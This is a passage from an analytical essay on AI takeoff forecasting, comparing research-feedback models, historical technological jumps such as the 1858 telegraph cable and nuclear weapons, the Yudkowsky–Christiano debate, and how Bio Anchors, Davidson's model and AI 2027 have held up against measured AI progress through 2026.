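The American estimate assumes that more research speeds up progress, so it is less certain than it looks. TFP and the number of researchers both rose so smoothly between 1948 and 2014 that the 66 yearly observations carry about as much information as three for separating λ from φ. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that research had no effect. They conclude that anyone who thinks a growing number of researchers drove American TFP needs other reasons to believe it.

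Choosing what to count as research is also hard. Bloom and colleagues considered studying the falling price of light but gave up because they couldn't measure all the relevant research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs.

Stockfish has better data, with frequent measurements of its efficiency and a daily count of the tests its developers ran. Erdil and colleagues fitted their model to the first 80 percent of the record. It predicted the rest slightly better than a model that ignored the amount of testing. They chose the cutoff with some hindsight, placing it after a jump in 2020, when Stockfish's developers added a neural network. With an earlier cutoff, the result would have depended mostly on how each model handled that jump.

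### When research speeds itself up

If machines do all the research, progress accelerates when r is above one, which is the same as the earlier condition that λ + φ exceeds one. Suppose r is 2 and the machines never duplicate each other's work. Once they have doubled the total research ever done, they are four times as productive. The next doubling requires twice as much research but takes half as long. If r is 0.5, the machines become only 1.41 times as productive, and the next doubling takes 41 percent longer.

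The threshold for accelerating growth is lower for a whole economy, because extra output can also pay for more machines. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, show that growth accelerates if r plus capital's exponent in production exceeds one. They take an estimate of 0.32 for r from Bloom and colleagues, so capital's exponent must be above 0.68. Capital has earned about 35 percent of income in American business, so today's economy is well below the threshold, but one in which machines did nearly all the work could exceed it.

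In practice, machines usually help with research long before they can do all of it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a condition that covers this case:

direct effect of existing ideas + effect through better tools > 1

Each effect is the percentage change in the flow of new ideas when the technology improves by 1 percent. If the effects add up to less than one, progress slows unless people do more research.

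### Why computers that design computers didn't run away

Engineers have used computers for decades to lay out new chips, simulate them and check them for errors. This creates a feedback loop, which people have long expected to become explosive. Ord notes that Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Moravec in 1999 wrote equations in which AI labour speeds up Moore's law. Instead, chip density kept doubling about every two years while the number of researchers grew 18-fold.

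A count of researchers doesn't include improvements in their computers, so any help from better computers appears as higher output per researcher, and r is an estimate of both effects combined. If researchers don't duplicate each other's work, an r of five implies a sum of 1 − 1/5, or 0.8. Cunningham and colleagues describe the figure for semiconductors as well below one, while this rough estimate is closer to one. In either case, chip progress would have slowed if the number of researchers had stayed constant.

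Fully automated chip research might not have slowed down. Suppose, for illustration, that better tools contributed 0.3 of the 0.8 and the direct effect of existing ideas contributed 0.5. If machines had done all the research, the tools' contribution would have been 1 and the sum 1.5, enough for progress to accelerate. On these numbers, progress didn't accelerate because computers did only part of the work. People still had to invent new designs and solve manufacturing problems, which limited the pace.

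Manufacturing also limited how quickly one generation of chips could help produce the next. Ord shows that progress can't become infinitely fast in finite time unless the time for each round of improvement shrinks towards zero, however large the gain from each round. Better design software doesn't remove the need to build factories and test new processes.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* disputes the use of a single threshold. In its model, AI has to become more efficient at the research tasks it already does and also learn new ones, and the returns on both must exceed one. With efficiency gains alone, the tasks people still do limit progress, and learning new tasks alone spreads a fixed amount of computing over more tasks. Chip design seems to be a case of efficiency gains alone, since computers became far faster but people kept many of the important tasks. For AI,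 the paper estimates returns of 1.07 for efficiency (95 percent range 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for new tasks (0.60 to 8.22). Both returns exceed one in 49 percent of its simulations.

Cunningham and colleagues are somewhat more cautious about AI. They estimate that each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They roughly estimate that the actual effect since the launch of coding agents is 9 percent, though it appears to be rising.

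### From the parts to the whole model

In chess, the growth in computing and the rating gain from added computing together account for most of the measured progress. Programs used about 38 percent more computing each year, and at 242 rating points per tenfold increase, that implies a gain of 34 points a year. The actual gain averaged 37.6. But this calculation covers only one game, and both inputs come from the same history as the result.

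Davidson's model also depends on how the share of cognitive work that AI can do grows with computing power, which none of these tests measured. Ten-year forecasts of transistor costs are typically off by a factor of about three, or half an order of magnitude, while his plausible range for the gap in computing power between partial and full automation spans seven orders of magnitude. Even a perfect forecast of computing costs would therefore remove little of the uncertainty about how long takeoff will last.

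In a feedback loop, small errors in r can also change whether research speeds up or slows down. Suppose machines do all the research and r is 0.9. After ten doublings of total research, the next doubling takes twice as long as the first. If r is 1.1, that doubling takes half as long as the first. This 0.2 difference is less than half the width of the range for Stockfish, which has the best data of the software fields in the table.

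## How often did earlier technologies jump far above trend?

Forecasts of computing costs assume that next year's progress will resemble last year's, apart from ordinary shocks. A takeoff like Yudkowsky's foom would be a far larger departure from trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) counts how often earlier technologies jumped well above trend.

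### Measuring a jump in years

The researchers pick a measure of progress, such as the span of the longest bridge, and collect its record values. They decide whether the records up to each point look more like a straight line or an exponential, and extend that trend to the next record. For a straight line:

size of jump = (new record − last record) ÷ earlier gain per year − years since the last record

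In one example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. It now stands at 800. The gain of 200 units took five years instead of 100, so the jump equals 95 years of progress at the earlier rate. For an exponential trend, the calculation uses logarithms.

AI Impacts records jumps that landed at least ten years ahead of the earlier trend, and labels a jump "large" if it was a hundred years or more ahead. It labels a jump "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that no plausible continuation would have reached the new record. The researchers judge this by eye.

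The first transatlantic telegraph cable, which carried its first messages in August 1858, is one of the largest jumps. Until then, the fastest way to send a message from New York to London was by ship. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that the cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. At that speed, 1,400 words take nine and a half days, which must be roughly how long the ship took.

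AI Impacts used a message of 140 characters, or about 24 words, which the cable could send in roughly four hours. Over 3,000 nautical miles, that is an average speed of 750 knots, up from 13 knots by ship. AI Impacts puts the jump at 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate. These rough figures imply that ships had been getting faster by about 0.35 knots a year, since a gain of 737 knots would take about 2,100 years at that pace.

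The answer depends heavily on the shape of the earlier trend. If ship speeds had been growing exponentially, the yearly gain of 0.35 knots would be a growth rate of 2.7 percent, and a 57-fold gain would take only about 150 years. The cable is a large jump under either trend, but a linear trend makes it look fourteen times larger than an exponential one does.

A technology's first working version often has no earlier trend to be compared with. Going from no scooters to one counts as infinitely many years of progress under this formula, so AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* treats first versions separately. The Wright brothers' first flight in 1903 therefore doesn't count as a jump in the distance that powered aeroplanes could fly.

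### Ten events in 38 trends

The investigation covers 21 case studies and 38 trends.

| | All jumps over ten years | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of jumps | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Share of the 38 trends | 53% | 39% | 42% | 32% |

Ten events produced the 14 large and robust jumps: an Egyptian pyramid, the steamship Great Eastern, the telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, a German long-range gun, the intercontinental missile and a new superconductor. The jumps outnumber the events because the pyramid set records on three measures of height, the Great Eastern on two measures of ship size and the flight on two measures of speed.

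Grace gives 37 trends at the start of her post but 38 later on. She lists five events with smaller robust jumps and 48 with less certain ones, which AI Impacts combines into 53. The total is 63 events with either grouping.

Large robust jumps were rare, with about one per thousand years in the average trend. They made up only 1.4 percent of new records but accounted for 14 percent of all progress. Faster growth often followed them. The rate of progress changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. Part of this link may come from the method, because when growth speeds up between two widely spaced records, the second one looks like a jump.

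AI Impacts started with trends in which somebody suspected a jump, discarded weak suggestions after a quick look, and collected data on the rest. So 32 percent is at best a loose upper limit on the share of similar trends that contain a jump. It is loose partly because the researchers studied some trends for only short periods and may have missed jumps outside those periods.

### Sempere's base rate

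Nuño Sempere, a forecasting researcher, tried to avoid this selection in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors presumably hadn't been thinking about jumps, read up briefly on each, and judged whether its progress had ever been discontinuous. He answered yes for 19, maybe for 13 and probably not for 18. He rated 12 of the jumps as big, a base rate of 24 percent across the 50 technologies.

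Sempere guessed that a third of the 12 technologies he linked to a big jump would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, or 4 in 50. This guess can be partly checked, because AI Impacts had already studied seven of the 12 and found large robust jumps in three. If that proportion held for all 12, about 5 in 50 would pass.

Some of Sempere's verdicts are doubtful. He posted the full list in the comments on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, where other readers objected to his claim that a new type of transistor, the MOSFET, was a big jump. At first the MOSFET was slower and less reliable than its rival, and computations per dollar improved at much the same pace before and after its invention in 1959. Quick judgements like these could err in either direction, though Sempere suspected that his interest in jumps made him see too many.

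Excluding printing, the technologies with big jumps took an average of 88 years to produce their first one, counting from 1750 or the technology's beginning, whichever was later. Sempere converts this to about 1 percent a year for technologies that jump at all. If a tenth of technologies have a large robust jump, the overall rate is 0.1 percent a year. For AI, he raised the share to 30 percent and the yearly rate to 2 percent, which gives an overall rate of 0.6 percent a year. He based these increases on his experience as a forecaster rather than a calculation.

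A reply to his list pointed out that these rates cover a technology's whole history, while the debate about takeoff concerns a jump at one stage. Over a three-year takeoff, 0.1 percent a year gives a chance of 0.3 percent, and 0.6 percent a year gives 1.8 percent. These figures assume that jumps are no more likely during takeoff than in other years. Believers in foom deny this, so they need arguments specific to AI that justify a much higher probability.

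### Nuclear weapons, flight and penicillin

The strength of an explosive is usually measured against the same weight of TNT. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives went from half the strength of TNT to twice its strength, which is two doublings. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. That added eleven more doublings at once, which would have taken about 5,600 years at the earlier pace. AI Impacts estimates the earlier rate differently and gets about 7,000 years. If strength had instead risen by the same amount each year, the increase would have taken three million years.

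On the available data, nuclear weapons put explosive energy per pound thousands of years ahead of trend, but destruction per dollar may not have jumped at all. The Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and Grace found no clear evidence that nuclear weapons were a cheaper way to destroy things than conventional ones. She calls the cost estimates very uncertain.

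Flight produced a jump in the speed of Atlantic crossings without any sudden improvement in aeroplanes. The Wright brothers' machine of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of the fastest ocean liners a few years later. Had it been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been about six years ahead of the trend in ship speeds. But it could fly only hundreds of feet, and the crossing required about 1,600 miles. Aeroplanes became faster every year while their range was still too short for the crossing. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown made it in 1919, in a modified bomber, they averaged 106 knots, about four times the liners' record and 351 years ahead of the earlier trend. The record for airspeed had no jump of more than ten years until 1956.

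Most passengers kept crossing the ocean by ship until the late 1950s. The speed record had jumped suddenly, but aircraft that could carry many people across safely and at a reasonable price took decades to develop.

American deaths from syphilis show no jump of more than ten years' progress between 1916 and 2015, although syphilis was one of the main uses of penicillin, a celebrated breakthrough. Deaths fell fastest slightly before penicillin could have been in wide use. Grace reports that penicillin may not have cured many more of the patients who took it than the previous drug did, and that drug had itself been a great improvement on mercury. Penicillin's main advantage was that it made treatment far less unpleasant, so more patients were likely to accept it. Penicillin may have produced a jump on some other measure that AI Impacts didn't examine, such as deaths from infected wounds.

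### When the measure changes

The same technology can be a huge jump or no jump at all, depending on what the researcher measures.

| Technology | Measure with the larger jump | Other measure |
|---|---|---|
| Telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message: 2,085 years | Data rate times distance, 1840–2015: nothing over ten years |
| Great Eastern, 1858 | Tonnage against an exponential trend: about 400 years | Tonnage against a hyperbolic trend: 11 to 13 years |
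| Transatlantic flight, 1919 | Crossing speed: 351 years | Airspeed record: nothing over ten years before 1956 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight: about 7,000 years | Destruction per dollar: no clear gain |

The Great Eastern is also relevant to the hyperbolic models discussed earlier. AI Impacts compared it with the Royal Navy's largest ships, which had been growing along a hyperbola that would reach infinite size in the late 1860s. The Great Eastern fitted that curve fairly well, and then growth stopped. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, Sempere instead measured the ship by length and found that it took 41 years, until 1899, for a longer passenger ship to appear.

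The ship weighed about five times as much as any before it, but it never filled its holds and lost money for years before its owners sold it to lay telegraph cables. Germany's Paris Gun of 1918 fired shells 25 miles into the air when the previous record was about one mile, but its payload was small and its barrel wore out quickly. Engineers could probably have built such a gun earlier if an army had wanted one.

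Large economic changes have also happened without a large jump above trend. Eli Whitney's 1793 cotton gin put the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of trend, and American cotton production was already growing very fast before then. The printing press didn't lift book production unusually far above trend in any one period, but afterwards production doubled every 43 years instead of every 104. None of the modern events came close to causing the one-year doubling of world output in Christiano's definition of takeoff.

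Jumps were most common in measures that capture only one feature of a product, such as a ship's size or a building's height. The 16 trends of this type averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 averaged 0.7. Six trends tracked something closer to a product's overall performance, and none had a large jump. If those six had been as likely as the average trend to contain a large jump, the chance of finding none would be about 5 percent. This is modest evidence that the measures most important to buyers change more smoothly.

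### Yudkowsky and Christiano on the past

In 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano held online conversations about AI takeoff, and much of their disagreement concerned older technologies. Christiano expected AI to develop like computers, aeroplanes, trains, solar panels and almost every other technology. He thought Yudkowsky expected it to develop like nuclear weapons, which Christiano considered the most extreme case in the historical record.

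Christiano gave two reasons for expecting gradual progress. Making something valuable usually takes a lot of work, and when the rewards are large, many people are already doing that work. A new technology therefore starts as a poor prototype with little economic effect and improves more predictably as investment grows. Big jumps should mostly happen where few people are trying. He argued that even the atomic bomb took years and tens of billions of dollars, and would have needed several more years and tens of billions more to become a much more cost-effective way to destroy things.

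Yudkowsky thought the Wright brothers' aeroplane was as good an example as the bomb. He said their earlier prototypes didn't fly at all, rather than flying 80 percent slower. Someone who studied transport trends before 1903 would have learned little about when the first aeroplane would fly or what it would be like. He also cited Bitcoin, since no earlier cryptocurrency had most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. But he expected world output to stay smooth until very late, because it adds up so many products and has so many bottlenecks. He considered the history of bridge spans irrelevant to AI.

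Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the conversations, clarified that on Christiano's view, the cost per mile of flight should fall gradually because many people are trying to reduce it, but the height an aircraft can reach may jump because hardly anyone is trying to increase it. The table compares the two views with the historical record.

| Question about past technologies | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Record |
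|---|---|---|---|
| How good is the first version? | Nearly always poor | Sometimes powerful at once | Poor for aeroplanes and the 1858 cable, powerful for nuclear weapons |
| Do measures that many people try to improve jump? | Rarely | No firm prediction | No large jump in six measures of overall performance, but a 351-year jump in Atlantic crossing speed |
| Where do jumps happen? | Mostly where few people are trying | No firm prediction | The Great Eastern and the Paris Gun fit Christiano's view; intercontinental missiles don't |

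Christiano's view does fairly well, with one serious exception. Liner companies had spent about eighty years making Atlantic crossings faster, but the speed record still jumped in 1919 because the new competitor, the airplane, came from outside their industry. He could answer that the measure that mattered was the cost of a passenger's crossing, which probably didn't jump that year.

Yudkowsky objected to this kind of answer. He argued that anyone looking back can find a trend line that leads to what happened, but that few people at the time made correct predictions from such lines. The table of measures above supports him, since a gradualist could choose cost for the bomb and airspeed for the aeroplane after seeing which measures changed smoothly. Christiano's claim can be tested fairly only if he names the measure in advance.

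Christiano made a similar complaint about Yudkowsky, who presented surprising events as evidence for his view without having predicted them. Every year, batteries, solar panels and microscopes improve about as much as expected, and Christiano thought Yudkowsky should lose credit for those years if he wanted credit for the surprises. Christiano offered to bet on almost any quantity Yudkowsky chose. Yudkowsky replied that he would also extend the trend for most near-term questions, so they had little to bet on. He was more interested in betting that at least one of a large group of trends would break upward, but they didn't agree on terms.

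Christiano has the stronger case here. If Yudkowsky's view is compatible with smooth progress in every ordinary technology, the example of nuclear weapons can show only that sudden jumps are possible, not that his view predicts the past better than Christiano's. Support for Yudkowsky's forecast has to come from his beliefs about intelligence.

### Warning signs

Jumps would be less worrying if there were visible signs of them beforehand. Grace suggests several possible signs, and the failures are as useful as the successes for judging them.

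| Possible sign | Large robust jumps that had it | Cases with the sign but no clear jump |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold the technology has to cross | Both telegraph cables, transatlantic flight, nuclear weapons, missiles | Radio, on message speed |
| A new principle | Nuclear weapons, the telegraph, superconductors | Radio, on message speed; penicillin, on syphilis deaths; optical fibre, on transatlantic data capacity |
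| Little earlier effort | The Great Eastern, the Paris Gun | Nobody has checked systematically |

A new principle alone is a poor guide to whether a technology will jump far above trend, and it can be hard to recognise in advance. Physicists believed their theory ruled out superconductors above about 30 kelvin (30 degrees above absolute zero). In 1986 researchers found a new kind of material that superconducted at about that temperature, and a year later a related one worked above 90 kelvin, a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate.

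Once scientists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, they could calculate how much energy a pound of uranium might release. A forecaster could therefore have seen in 1939 that the atomic bomb might be a huge jump, but could not have made that calculation in 1937. A comment on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* contrasts this with steam, where Thomas Savery built a commercial engine in 1698 and Sadi Carnot worked out the theory of its efficiency only in 1824. The comment goes too far in calling the first bombs close to the physical optimum, since the one dropped on Hiroshima split less than 2 percent of its uranium.

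Thresholds are the most promising sign of a coming jump. In the clearest cases, a technology was already improving faster than its rivals but couldn't compete until it passed a threshold on some other measure. Radio also had to reach across the Atlantic before it could compete there, but it made transatlantic messages only a little faster because the telegraph was already fast. A forecaster therefore has to estimate how far ahead of its rivals a new technology will be when it crosses the threshold.

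Intercontinental missiles are the best example, because their speed follows from their range. A missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown ball. Ignoring air and the curve of the Earth, a missile launched at 45 degrees has:

average speed over the ground = √(gravity × range ÷ 2)

A ballistic missile with a range of 1,600 miles would travel at about 6,900 knots, close to the 7,000 that Grace gives. Aircraft were then crossing the Atlantic at a few hundred knots. Anyone in the early 1950s who saw that rockets would soon have the range could have predicted that the speed of delivering a weapon would jump by hundreds of years of progress at the earlier rate. The first successful test was in August 1957, and the early missiles flew at around 10,000 knots.

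Yudkowsky's case for foom also depends on a threshold. He compares self-improving AI to a nuclear pile, a stack of uranium in which each neutron produces k new ones on average. If k is 0.99, one neutron leads to a total of 100, and if k is 0.999, to 1,000. If k is above one, the reaction grows until something stops it. A small change in the pile can greatly change the output, but physicists can measure how close the pile is to the threshold. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team watched the neutron count rise as they stacked the first pile in Chicago, and used it to predict the size at which the reaction would sustain itself.

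For AI, the nearest equivalent to the neutron count is how much each improvement speeds up further research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate this at roughly 9 percent, below a threshold of 15 percent. Christiano expected AI that could transform itself over a couple of years to appear well before AI that could do so in hours. Yudkowsky agreed about the order but not about the length of the gap. Researchers would have time to see the threshold coming if AI advanced through a series of small improvements, but a single new method that took AI most of the way there would give them about as little warning as physicists had of the 1987 superconductor.

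## How have takeoff models done on AI itself so far?

Bio Anchors (2020) and the Full Takeoff Model (2023) predicted dates for full automation that are still in the future, but both models depend on growth rates that researchers have since measured.

### The growth of effective compute

Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares both models' assumptions about effective compute with Epoch AI's measurements. John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) does the same for Davidson's model. In the table, 1.3 means growth of 30 percent a year.

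| Yearly multiple | Bio Anchors | Full Takeoff Model | Recent estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency | 1.3 | 1.2 to 1.3 | about 3, possibly 10 |
| Computation per dollar | 1.3 | 1.3 once investment picks up | 1.35 to 1.6 |
| Spending on the largest training run | about 2.2 | 1.9 | about 2.5 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 2.5 to 3.6 | 10.7 to 12 |

Cotra was close on the cost of computation and fairly close on spending. According to *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, she expected a $20 million training run by the end of 2020, but GPT-3 cost $4.6 million that year. She also expected a $1 billion run by 2025. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, cost about $400 million to train.

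Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, had two more years of data than Cotra but did worse. In 2022, their median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by about 2025 was $35 million. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* calculates that the superforecasters' assumptions would have moved Cotra's median date from 2050 to around 2090.

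Cotra's large error was on software. Her main source was a study of image-recognition programs, in which the computing needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving time of two to three years, partly because researchers can work directly on a narrow test but nobody could yet do so for transformative AI. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this assumption than on the other main ones. If software efficiency triples each year, the computing needed halves every seven or eight months.

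Alexander describes the gap between GPT-3 and the AI that Cotra was forecasting as about twelve orders of magnitude. By a rough calculation, growth of 3.6 times a year would close that gap in 22 years. Changing only the software figure, to 3, shortens this to 13 years, and using all the newer figures shortens it to 12.

Neither model's main forecast can be checked yet. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that Bio Anchors gave about an 8 percent chance that developers could afford the necessary computing by 2030. The lack of an economic transformation by late 2026 therefore doesn't count against the model. But Cotra's sensitivity analysis gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as the median Alexander now considers typical.

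Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing AI would need to transform the economy if it only had to plan seconds ahead, and if it had to plan weeks or years ahead. The assumption that seconds would be enough has failed, since AI systems can now do most tasks that take a person a few seconds, and many that take hours, without having done so. Alexander finds that dropping the less plausible comparisons hardly changes her forecast, because the high and low ones roughly cancel out.

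### What the software figure measures

Researchers disagree widely about how fast software is improving. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimates a factor of about 3 a year from the falling price of running AI, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. For training, *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Ho, 2026) gives a best guess of 10 a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the cost of matching earlier AI falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. Even the bottom of Ho's range is well above Cotra's 1.3.

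A more basic problem is that software and computing may not be separate factors. In experiments Ho describes, the Transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, in training runs of 10^15 calculations, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. In both takeoff models, a better algorithm multiplies efficiency by the same factor at any scale. If the gain instead grows with scale, some of the measured software progress comes from larger training runs, and that progress would slow if the runs stopped growing.

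Better training data may account for much of the rest. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, and Ho notes that AI improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. A compute-driven model has to count any improvement that compute can't explain as software progress. This keeps the model consistent with the data but makes effective compute hard to refute.

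### Davidson's model with newer inputs

Crox's update moves full automation from 2040 to around 2030, but measured trends account for only part of the change.

| Settings | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Davidson's original settings | 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates | late 2034 |
| Crox's estimate of how much AI could already automate | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

The second change is based on a judgement that the AI of 2024 could automate 2.5 percent of AI research tasks. Crox considers anything from 1 to 10 percent plausible. Given Davidson's gap between partial and full automation, the 2.5 percent figure implies that full automation needs 2 × 10^32 calculations instead of 10^36, 5,000 times fewer.

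Even the first change could have been made in two ways. To reproduce a software multiple of 3, Crox kept Davidson's return of 1.25 doublings of software efficiency per doubling of research input, and raised the growth of research input to a factor of 2.4 a year. He could instead have kept Davidson's input growth of 18 percent a year, but he would then have needed a return of about 6.6. Both settings match the measured progress, but the second would make progress accelerate much more sharply once AI does its own research. The record since 2023 is therefore enough to correct the model's speed, but not to determine how strong its feedback loop is.

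Crox also described several scenarios. In the most aggressive one, AI saturates tests such as FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, around the end of 2025. It soon does most of the research for some mathematics papers, and it can do every task in the economy by the end of 2026. AI actually scored about 40 percent on FrontierMath at the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of open mathematics problems. These mathematics results came less than a year later than in the scenario, but nothing in the economy suggests that full automation is close, so the scenario's step from test scores to the share of work AI can do is doubtful.

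### The AI 2027 curves

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. It came with a forecast of when AI would outperform the best human programmers. One of the forecast's two methods extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizons. An 80 percent time horizon of one hour means an AI succeeds four times out of five on tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

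That June, titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, plotted the forecast's curves against METR's earlier measurements and examined the code. The forecasters had set the starting horizon at exactly 15 minutes, with no uncertainty. Their exponential curve used an estimate of the current doubling time instead of METR's fit to the whole record, although the recent speed-up could have been temporary. They also gave about 40 percent probability to a superexponential curve, in which each doubling takes less time than the last.

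A superexponential curve has implications for the past as well as the future. If the next doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10 percent less time, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months. By the same rule, the doubling ten steps earlier took 14 months, so a record of steady doublings would be evidence against the curve. METR's record was too short and noisy to identify the right curve. In one of titotal's examples, two superexponential curves with three adjustable numbers each fit the data closely, but one reaches infinity by 2030 while the other gives a horizon of a few months.

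The forecasters also disagreed about how long a horizon AI would need to count as a superhuman programmer. Eli Lifland thought ten years, while his co-author Nikola Jurkovic chose six weeks, a difference of more than six doublings.

Lifland checked the critique for factual errors, accepted some of its points and promised changes to the write-up, but disagreed about method. A revised model in June addressed a few of the objections, though titotal thought most still applied. Lifland has since said that his own median of 2030 looks better than his model's date of December 2028.

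The AI Futures Model, which followed in December 2025, represents the automation of AI research in more detail and assumes less of a speed-up before AI can do all the coding. These changes moved the forecast for full automation of coding from 2027 or 2028 to about 2032. The developers said that changes to the model had moved their views more than new data had. The forecast still depended heavily on the assumed growth curve for time horizons. A reader who set them to grow exponentially with effective compute got 2042.

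Early in 2026, titotal judged that METR's simple exponential had held up for nearly a year and the superexponential forecast had not. The evidence soon became less clear. By April the 80 percent time horizon had reached three hours, twelve times the forecasters' starting value a year earlier. That implies a doubling about every three and a half months, but two data points aren't enough to tell whether the growth is a steep exponential or superexponential.

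The model developers have moved their dates both earlier and later. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) acknowledges that time horizons have huge weaknesses as a guide, because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to full automation. It adds forecasts based on revenue and on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

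The simple version of the uplift forecast assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that the doubling time is five months, and that full automation corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. His sources for present uplift range from a METR study that found as little as 1.04, which METR considered biased downwards, to a survey of Anthropic employees that averaged 4. Starting from 1.04 gives 44 months, and starting from 4 gives 13. Kokotajlo found it striking that all his methods gave similar dates, but he chose the main settings for each, and the update acknowledges that subconscious bias may have influenced such choices.

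The same update estimates that events have moved at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*. The story's predictions about coding in early 2026 held up well. Its predictions were wrong about China, whose government has not merged the country's AI projects, and about how prominent AI would become as a public issue.

### How different forecasters did

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

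| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | 2054 (median of AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
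| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company | $38 billion in September 2026 (*AI 2027*) | about $65 billion |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The revenue figures are annualised, so they show what a company would earn in a year at its current rate. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may be too high.

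The errors are largest for mathematics and programming, and much smaller for how many tasks people do with AI. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd reports that they were right. So people could underestimate AI's abilities and still forecast its economic effects well, at least over this period.

Short-term forecasts have done better than Todd's headline suggests. In a survey reported in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7. For simple computer tasks, the median was 60 percent and the actual score was 72.6. The only large miss was on a cybersecurity test, where AI scored 20 points higher than expected. But in early March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her mid-January predictions about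 software engineering in 2026 already felt much too conservative.

### Revenue, investment and GDP

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue of $100 billion is about 0.1 percent of world output. Davidson estimated that AI would have to add about $500 billion a year to GDP to have automated 1 percent of cognitive tasks, and about $10 trillion a year to have automated 20 percent, the point at which his takeoff begins. AI's benefits may be several times what customers pay for it, but $100 billion is so far below $10 trillion that his takeoff has probably not started. His forecast of its length remains untested.

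Investment has already surged. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold each year and OpenAI's threefold. Davidson expected investment to surge once AI could readily do about 6 percent of cognitive tasks. Either AI can already do far more than companies use it for, or investors acted earlier than he assumed.

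The feedback from AI to AI research has begun. METR (2026) considers many claims of an acceleration credible but finds it hard to tell how large the effect is. At OpenAI, contributors to the Codex programming tool completed very demanding pieces of code on about 2 percent of working days in mid-2025 and 8 percent in mid-2026, according to Epoch AI. This suggests faster programming, but it doesn't measure how much faster research becomes.

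Nearly every economic model is consistent with AI having had no visible effect on GDP so far. AI helps with 5.7 percent of work tasks. If it cut the cost of those tasks by a fifth, and labour earned 60 percent of income, Acemoglu's rule would give a gain of 0.7 percent, or about 0.2 points a year over three years. Ordinary fluctuations in growth could easily hide that. But 0.7 percent is also about the most Acemoglu expected in a decade. If savings are that large and use keeps spreading, his forecast will prove too low long before GDP shows a boom.

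Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, in which growth stays near 2 percent for now, also fits the data so far. Their faster simulation starts with income per person growing by 4.2 percent a year, and a rise to that rate would be easy to notice. The faster simulation may still describe later years.

Roodman's hyperbola is doing worse. It implies average growth of 11 percent a year from 2019 to 2037. If growth has been about 3 percent a year so far, it would have to average nearly 17 percent a year over the remaining eleven years.

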